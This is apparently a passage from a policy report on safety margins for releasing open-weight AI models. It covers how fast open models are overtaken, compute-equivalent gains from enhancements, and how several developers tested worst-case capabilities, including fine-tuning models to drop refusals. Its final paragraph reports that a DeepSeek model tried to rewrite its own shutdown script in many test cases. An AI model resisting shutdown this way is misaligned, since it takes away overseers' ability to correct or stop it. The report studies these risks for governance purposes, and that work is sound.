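| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025, but Epoch's general figure went up slightly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against comparing models from different periods on one set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 did well on tests in January 2025, but they say nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas open models in mid-2026 can do many of the same coding tasks as closed ones.

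All these figures describe models roughly as their developers released them. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capability. The best derivatives may be closer to the closed models than the table suggests.

### How long an open model leads

The replacement argument depends more on how often a better open model appears. Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026 give the following sequence of leading open models.

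| Leading open model | Released | ECI | Days until the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | – |

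A leader lasted 76 days on average. The scores are uncertain by several points, so some changes of leader may not be real, and the true average may be longer.

People keep using a model after it loses the lead. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The other five were older or of a different kind. Downloads are weak evidence, because someone who wants a cheap chatbot has different needs from someone who wants a dangerous capability. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a better example. Cursor released it in May 2026, a month after Kimi K2.6 came out, but had built it on the older Kimi K2.5. Switching would have meant repeating much of the expensive training.

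### Improved old models and untouched new ones

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, switching to a newer Qwen model of the same size improved the AIME 2024 score more than training the older one on the worked solutions did. The older model scored 10.0 after that training, while the newer one scored 16.5 without it.

An older model with a stronger training recipe can outperform a newer one. After distillation from R1, Llama 3.1 8B scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024 as Apertus 1.5 8B, which came out over two years later. Apertus wasn't the best small model available in 2026, and the test settings may differ, but a developer evidently can't assume that a newer model of the same size will be better.

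To keep up with the best open models in general ability, an old model would have had to gain about 9 ECI points a year, since the leading score rose by 11.7 points in 15 months. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released four and a half months after Llama 3.1 70B, scored only 2 points higher, a rate of about 5 points a year. It also scored slightly below Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size released between the two Llama models.

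DeepSeek did much better with V3, raising its score from 133.1 in December 2024 to 146.5 with V3.2 eleven months later. Epoch estimates that V3.2's total training compute was only about a quarter larger than V3's, which suggests that DeepSeek mostly continued training the same model. DeepSeek lost the lead among open models to Qwen3-235B in July 2025 and took it back in December. Most outside groups could not have matched DeepSeek's work on V3, but the weights were public, so a group with similar skills and resources could have tried.

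### Calculating when a newer model overtakes

Let *d* be the old model's lead over the best other open model on the day of its release. Let *a* be the number of points a year that people add to the old model, and *r* the yearly rise in the best score among other open models. The others catch up after

*t* = *d* / (*r* − *a*)

years. If *a* is at least as large as *r*, they never do.

Suppose the threshold is 70, the model scores 52 at release, and the best other open model scores 46, so *d* is 6. Suppose also that the best score among the other open models rises by 12 points a year. These numbers and the two growth rates in the table are invented.

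| Growth of the old model | Others catch up after | Score at that point | Old model reaches 70 after | Others reach 70 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points a year | 9 months | 55 | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 10 points a year | 3 years | 82 | 1.8 years | 2 years |

With slow growth, the replacement argument works. The old model's derivatives fall behind other models while still well below the threshold, and those other models reach it two and a half years before the derivatives would. With fast growth, the release produces an open system above the threshold about ten weeks before anyone else's model would have reached it. This effect is real but much smaller than a margin calculated for the old model alone would suggest.

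Real scores rise in jumps, so the lead can change hands several times, as it did between DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer should therefore use a high estimate of *a* and a low estimate of *r*. With central estimates for both, the developer would have a good chance of being wrong about which model reaches the threshold first. The scores should also measure the dangerous skill itself rather than overall ability. Kimi K2.5 was the strongest open model overall in early 2026, but DeepSeek V3.2 beat it on two of Cursor's three tests.

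### Releases that justify one another

If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes this criticism of OpenAI, which released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The paper calls that standard "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks.

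Small improvements can add up to a large one. The leading open model on Epoch's scores changed six times between January 2025 and April 2026, and no change added more than 3.6 points. Each developer could truthfully have said that its model was only a little better than what people already had. Together, the six changes added 11.7 points, which is more than the difference of about 8 points that Epoch reports between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

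A developer could reply, often correctly, that holding back alone would change very little because a rival would soon publish something similar. *Beyond the Binary* complains about the same situation, in which one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. But if the rivals reason the same way, each is relying on the others to release, and none of them can use the comparison with other models to decide when to stop.

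Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would stop the drift, but it would also count abilities that everyone has had for years as new risks. An absolute threshold seems better. Below the threshold, a developer can still use marginal risk to decide how much a small step matters, as long as it doesn't use marginal risk to move the threshold.

### Reasons to choose an older model

The most capable open model may be too expensive for the person who wants it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 was two months newer and got further, but someone could run V4-Pro 38 times for the same money. They may also lack the hardware to run the newest model.

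Small models also get replaced, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI performance within a year. The useful comparison is between an old model and the best newer one that the same person could afford to run.

An old model can also remain attractive because of its pretraining data. If developers begin removing documents about biological threats, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their experiments, newer models may be better at almost everything except that subject. An older model trained on unfiltered data could then remain the best starting point for that subject for years, and its capability gains would still matter long after it had dropped out of the general rankings.

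Add-ons can also keep people on an old model, as they probably did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A group that has spent months training one language model has a similar reason to stay with it.

### If the replacements stop

This argument holds only if someone keeps publishing better weights. Meta and Alibaba have both published leading open models, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark (April 2026) and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) as available only through an online service. Mozilla's September ranking of leading models had a separate category for weights that a developer had promised but not yet released.

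Governments could also intervene. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to AsiaOne, China proposed export controls in October on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would not end Chinese releases. It could still let the government delay or refuse a release.

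For now, there seems to be a good supply of new open models. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights that summer, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. But releases are most likely to stop when open models approach a dangerous level of capability, because companies and governments will then have the strongest reason to stop them. If they stopped, the open models already released would remain the best available, possibly for years.

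In the example with slow growth, suppose releases stop after one year. The best newer model stays at 58, and the old one, which fell behind after nine months, passes it again after eighteen. In practice, people would probably improve the newer model instead. Another developer's margin, rather than that of the old model's developer, would then have to cover the growth.

### The first open model near a threshold

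The first open model to approach a dangerous level has no open equivalent to compare it with. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 may have been such a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. They concluded that its release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though it could also help defenders.

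Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but Barry also found GLM-5.3 to be the best open model on cyber. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model with comparable abilities, had existed for about five months when Fasano and colleagues did their analysis. Anthropic had restricted it to trusted defenders, so it did not give attackers the same help. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers additional help even by Kapoor and colleagues' original comparison, which includes closed models in the baseline.

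People who favor openness dispute how much harm this does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls that claim overstated because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

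At the recent rate, another open model would probably overtake the first dangerous one within two or three months. But AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and an early release shortens that time. If the first model is still slightly below the threshold, someone else can shorten it too by improving the model.

The developer of such a model should set its margin for the full period *T*, as if no replacement were coming. A developer whose model clearly trails other open models on the dangerous skill can reasonably use a smaller margin, but it should first check that a better alternative is already public and runs on modest hardware.

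## Setting a margin with compute-equivalent gains

The developer of the first open model near a dangerous level has to decide how large a safety margin to leave. Past gains were measured on different tests, so in 2023 Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which leads to a simple release rule. The estimates are too rough to show that any given release is safe, but they suggest that a tenfold margin might last only a year or two.

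### How to calculate the gain

To find the CEG of an enhancement, a researcher would:

1. measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement
2. measure its score with the enhancement
3. estimate *C*′, the training compute at which an unenhanced model would match the second score
4. divide the two, so that CEG = *C*′/*C*.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. Together they did better than the 175-billion-parameter version without a verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's CEG was more than 26.

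Where they found no such pair, they sometimes extended a trend. One paper compared a verifier trained on human checks of every reasoning step with one trained only on whether final answers were right. Checking every step raised the mathematics score by 8 points. The same paper had results for a model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute, which scored 72% where the smaller model scored 52%. So 200 times the compute added 20 points. If each further multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is worth

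200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute. The trend rests on two data points, so nothing in the data tests whether it is really a straight line. The answer also depends heavily on how much compute helps. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point gain would have had a CEG of about 69.

### The range of gains and costs

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (harnesses that organize a model's work), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. The table gives examples of each.

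| Kind | Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
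| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 in school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier trained on every reasoning step | About 8 in mathematics | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Data | Orca, trained on GPT-4's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
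| Data | Minerva, trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two tests, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed compute-equivalent gains were above 5, and some were above 20. The one-time compute needed to achieve them was typically under 1% of that used for pretraining, and sometimes under 0.01%. These figures leave out labor, which can be considerable. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 human judgments, which would take over 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

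The higher cost of each use would matter much less to someone who needs a dangerous capability to work a few times than to a company serving millions of customers.

### A release rule in units of compute

Suppose a developer expects a model trained with compute *C*\* to reach the dangerous threshold without any enhancement. It could estimate *C*\* by training a series of smaller models with the same recipe, testing each one on the dangerous skill, and extending the trend. If its own model used compute *C*, the margin is *C*\*/*C*, and the release passes only if

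combined gain over the horizon ≤ *C*\*/*C*.

A tenfold margin covers one enhancement with a gain of 8. If a second enhancement also has a gain of 8 and the two gains multiply, the combined gain is 64 and the model passes the threshold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a figure invented for this example, the margin would be about 33-fold. That would cover four twofold gains, which multiply to 16, but not two eightfold gains, which multiply to 64.

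The margin also has to cover people who simply add compute. Cursor estimates that the total compute behind Composer 2.5 was about 6.7 times what Moonshot had used on the base model. If the extra compute had been as productive as the original, it would have used up most of a tenfold margin even without a better method. It was probably less productive, at least for general ability, because a network of fixed size benefits less and less from more training.

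### How gains combine

The rule depends on whether gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected that they don't, at least for enhancements aimed at the same task, but found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. In one example that supports their suspicion, DeepMind's AlphaCode project added six enhancements to a programming model one after another, and three of the six steps lowered the score. The six together had a CEG of only about 6. Yet generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs then gave a further CEG of over 100, so a model that has already had many enhancements may still have much to gain.

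The best measurements of combined gains come from pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. If two enhancements with gains of 8 each fell short by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, they would combine to about 16 instead of 64, which still exceeds a tenfold margin. Post-training methods may combine differently from changes to a network's design.

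Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate the quantity a release decision needs, which is how far all known enhancements together would take one fixed model as the years pass. They counted the largest gain in full and reduced each smaller one:

combined gain = *g*₀ × *g*₁^*m* × *g*₂^(*m*²) × …

Here *g*₀ is the gain from the strongest kind of enhancement, *g*₁ the next strongest, and so on. The constant *m* is 1 if gains multiply fully and 0 if only the largest counts. For late 2023, the paper's running totals for the five kinds were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Their product is about 860 million, which is not credible. With *m* = 0.6, the paper's preferred value, the formula gives about 45,000.

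They chose 0.6 largely by judgment and also tried other values. The first and third columns of the table are theirs, and the other columns are derived from those two.

| Value of *m* | Two gains of 8 combine to | Growth per year | Growth over three years | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 4 times | 63 times | 20 months |
| 0.45 | 20 | 6 times | 250 times | 15 months |
| 0.6 | 28 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 12 months |
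| 0.8 | 42 | 40 times | 63,000 times | 7 or 8 months |

Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the numbers too seriously, and the three-year column is the least reliable. The trend covers enhancements published between 2020 and 2023, many of them tested on different models, whereas the gains from enhancing one old model should eventually run out. They point out that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

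Taken literally, tenfold growth a year would make the rule very strict. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a three-year horizon, a developer could release only models trained with 10²³ operations or fewer, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A developer could reasonably doubt that result but would need evidence for a lower growth rate, and there isn't much.

### Problems with the published figures

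The individual estimates have errors in both directions. Many are lower bounds, because beating a model with 26 times the compute shows only that the gain was above 26. But estimates may also be too high, because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method did best.

Estimating gains by extending a trend can produce unrealistic numbers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of Google's PaLM models and used it to estimate Minerva's gain on MATH, a set of competition problems. The estimate for Minerva's cleaned data combined with a vote among many answers was 1,200,000. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. A direct comparison is safer. An 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat a 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which shows only that the cleaned data had a gain above 67.

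A badly trained comparison model also inflates the gain. Step-by-step reasoning had a CEG above 9 with the PaLM models, some of which were trained on too little text for their size. With models that were probably better trained, Davidson and colleagues found a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

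Gains also depend on the task. Toolformer did not get significantly better at translation even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-tuned model, had a CEG of over 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. For some agent tasks the CEG is undefined, because no amount of pretraining lets a model browse the web without a browser.

Even on one kind of task, another model's past gains may be a poor guide to how much a new model will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs on two small base models, using up to 1,532 competition problems. Separate runs on the same base largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the pattern of improvement correlated only weakly (0.25) between the two bases. Signals available before training, such as how often the base already solved a problem,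 explained at most 30% of the explainable variation. A developer would therefore learn more from a few trial runs on its own model than from a table of other models' gains.

Finally, the size of a gain depends on what it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The rule therefore needs the same fixed recipe for both *C* and *C*\*. If a developer estimates *C*\* from models trained with last year's recipe, but trains its new model with one that is three times as efficient, an apparent tenfold margin is actually only about 3.3-fold.

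### Estimates since 2023

The 2023 list did not include the most important enhancement of the following years, which was training models to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from this training by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and reading off how much pretraining would have been needed to match the reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Estimates across several tests and models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, although the extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

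About half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, seems to come from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answers. This estimate is based on Anthropic's Claude models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI notes that a very large CEG can be hypothetical, since there may not be enough text in the world to pretrain the model it implies.

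A developer that had listed every known enhancement at the end of 2023 and left a margin for each would still have missed this one. A margin therefore also has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, which is a reason to base it on a yearly growth rate instead of a list.

Estimates of that rate vary, and several that sound relevant measure something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last about two years, and a margin would have to be 27-fold to last three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year for software progress as a whole, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still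 higher estimate.

The last two figures describe how quickly new models come to need less training compute to reach a given level. A new model can have a better design and better pretraining data, but these don't improve weights released three years ago. A developer that used 60 as its own model's growth rate would be mistaking the whole field's progress for that of one checkpoint.

### The gain from better teachers

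Davidson and colleagues note that learning from a teacher cannot improve the largest models, because the teacher must be a better and larger model. This limit made sense for a company improving its best model in 2023, but it doesn't apply to weights that stay public, because the best closed models are usually already ahead and better teachers become available later.

Lifland and colleagues limited their estimate in the same way. They put the gain from a teacher model at about 10 but left it out of the running total, so their figure of tenfold growth a year excludes the method behind many of the largest gains in open models since then.

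DeepSeek's distilled models allow a rough update of the figure for Orca. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did about as well on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 21 times as many parameters but was not distilled from a reasoning model. If both models had been trained on the same amount of text, the CEG from distillation in mathematics would be about 21. That is probably too high, because the small model's pretraining included extra mathematics, which explains part of its performance. The small model did much worse than the larger one in graduate-level science.

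If students seldom do much better than their teachers, the best available teacher roughly caps this kind of gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. For a model that matches the world's best at release, the cap would start at 1 and rise to about 10 after one year and 1,000 after three.

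Most students will stay well below such a ceiling. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to do alone what a teacher model did with a harness. Students the same size as the teacher never quite caught up, although larger students and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap. This should reassure a developer only a little, because anyone with the weights can also run the model in the harness.

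### Compute or test scores

A margin in test scores avoids much of this conversion. The evaluation group METR (2024) measured one for GPT-4 on 195 tasks for AI agents, such as fixing a faulty server. In a simple harness, the base model succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had post-trained succeeded about 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

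METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. The finding was reasonable in March 2024, but METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and reasoning models did not yet exist. If a developer had relied on the finding to set an 8-point margin for an open model, the margin would not have allowed for the gains that came with reasoning models.

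The same results can be roughly converted into compute. OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5. If a 25-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10, METR's 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(8/25), or about 2.

If scores rise by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, a margin in points and a margin in compute are the same rule in different units. In the invented example of a model that scores 52 against a threshold of 70, the margin is 18 points. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, those 18 points equal a 118-fold margin in compute. If it adds 40 points, they equal only an 11-fold margin. A developer that doesn't know how its model's dangerous skill improves with compute can't tell whether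 its margin in compute is large or small.

Test scores seem the better basis for the decision because they measure the dangerous skill directly. Lifland and colleagues came to a similar view while working on their estimate, and tentatively recommend that future work track raw performance. Measuring gains in compute is still a useful check, because it lets a developer compare gains across different tests and can show that a single known enhancement would use up a margin that looks wide in test points.

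Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures, such as restricting a model's release, apply below the level of capability considered dangerous. They did not propose a number for its size. A developer could build the buffer into its tests by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. They add that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can block risky enhancements, but nobody can do that for open weights.

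A lower pass mark works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Before distillation, Llama 3.1 8B scored far too low on AIME 2024 to trigger a 10% rule, so a developer should also apply the buffer to a distilled version of its model.

A developer should also publish the size of its margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company because it says its assessments incorporate uncertainty about later enhancements but gives no figure. Without a figure, outsiders can't compare the margin with the gains people later achieve.

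## How developers test and decide before releasing weights

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and tested the result. Thinking Machines has since published a similar but less demanding assessment of its Inkling models, and DeepSeek has written down conditions under which it would keep its best weights private. All three approaches are better than testing only the version the public will download. But none of the three has published a safety margin that specifies its size and the period it covers, so it is hard to tell how much later improvement their decisions allow for.

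### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests the wrong model, because determined people can train a downloaded copy further. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using the reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI's own reasoning models.

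The team imagined an opponent with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialized data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this opponent could not train a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

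OpenAI calls the relevant threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both subjects, so the team compared gpt-oss with o3. In biology, they also compared it with the open models Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and an updated DeepSeek R1.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
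|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before and after the training | Substantial gains on many tests | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Trained gpt-oss and o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the others | Behind, or level at zero |
| Trained gpt-oss and other open models | Usually ahead, often by little | Not compared |

The biology training included practice with a web browser. On one test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version scored above the experts' level of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have mistaken refusal for a lack of ability. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the trained model still fell short of human experts, even though the team had added training data for that skill. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the trained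 model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the updated R1 with browsing.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into programs set up for the purpose. This hardly improved its score on professional-level challenges. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The team also tried fine-tuning the model on another model's successful solutions and choosing among several possible actions at each step, but neither added more than four points.

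Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. They think a well-funded group searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. If anything, their biology comparison overstated gpt-oss's ability relative to other open models, because the others got no special training. They had no such comparison for hacking, so their belief that the added risk there was small rests mainly on gpt-oss's poor scores.

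### What the study bounds

The trained model's scores are a lower bound on what someone could have got out of gpt-oss, even in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and further pretraining might add more capability. They suggest that more biology text might not bring quick gains, because o4-mini had seen about twice as much of some biology data and was no better at biology than gpt-oss. That is weak evidence, because half of a large collection may still contain most of its facts, and OpenAI had also filtered out the most hazardous documents altogether.

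OpenAI measured the tested capability *c* in the release condition unusually well. It also measured part of the later gain *G*, but only for one budget on one date. It did not estimate what people could do with the teacher models and methods of 2026 or 2027.

The study assumes an opponent with a seven-figure budget, but the computing used to train gpt-oss also cost a seven-figure sum, about $4.2 million. An opponent with several million dollars could therefore afford the computing to train a similar model, though probably not the staff and data. The study's budget is generous compared with the cost of most public derivatives, but Cursor probably spent several times more adapting Kimi K2.5.

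The hacking results need particular care because when every model scores zero on a test, a model that narrowly fails looks the same as one that is nowhere near succeeding. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. They were not surprised that more training on hacking did little, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent. But Moonshot had also trained Kimi K2.5 as an agent, and Cursor still improved it a great deal. Outside groups have since learned to fix general weaknesses of this kind.

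OpenAI also did not say how far o3 was below the High threshold. The gap may have been small. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in July it began treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. On that evidence, gpt-oss with extra training, which was about as capable as o3, was roughly three months behind a system that OpenAI treated as High. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT Agent had better tools as well as a different model, but it does not suggest a margin meant to last for years.

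The obvious way to check the estimate is to run the same tests on the best derivatives of gpt-oss a year or more later. Nobody seems to have published such results, so the estimate is neither confirmed nor refuted. The best-known derivatives, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, don't help much. Those models are classifiers that judge text against a written policy, and how well they do this is little evidence of how dangerous a derivative of the same weights could be.

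The missing forecast probably matters less for gpt-oss now that people can download much stronger open models, such as GLM-5.3. But Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and warn that a series of releases could get there in small steps.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It recognized that similar test results were not enough to rule this out, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make a harmful capability easier to use.

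The company's internal tests covered dangerous technical subjects, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages that could include images or sound. Four outside organizations also got early access:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users, including children |
| FAR.AI | Hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
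| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where they tested safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The company then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to other open models.

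OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply and then trained it in the dangerous subjects themselves. The Inkling study, as Thinking Machines describes it, stopped after the compliance training. It shows what the model could already do once it stopped refusing, which is a good measure of *c*, but it hardly tests how much more someone could teach the model. Thinking Machines calls it a study of worst-case capabilities, which seems too strong. OpenAI's results show why training in the dangerous subjects is worth doing, since some of gpt-oss's gains in biology came from improved ability in the subject rather than from compliance alone.

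Thinking Machines used a wider range of outside testers than OpenAI did, and those testers covered more kinds of misuse. But it published its conclusions without the scores behind them, so readers can't tell how far Inkling was from any threshold or how much it differed from other open models. The decision to release the weights was probably still reasonable. If stronger models were already free to download, as the company says, a larger gain from fine-tuning Inkling would have mattered little.

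### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing severe risks from its models. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but for the first time described when it would withhold them.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still be placed in the top tier for cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will approve online access and the release of weights separately.

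| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, mitigations, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines must show a documented safety margin |

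DeepSeek refers to five red lines, or levels of risk it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework defines each risk by where someone uses the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

Before it releases any model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that surround its online service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. In a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for an open release.

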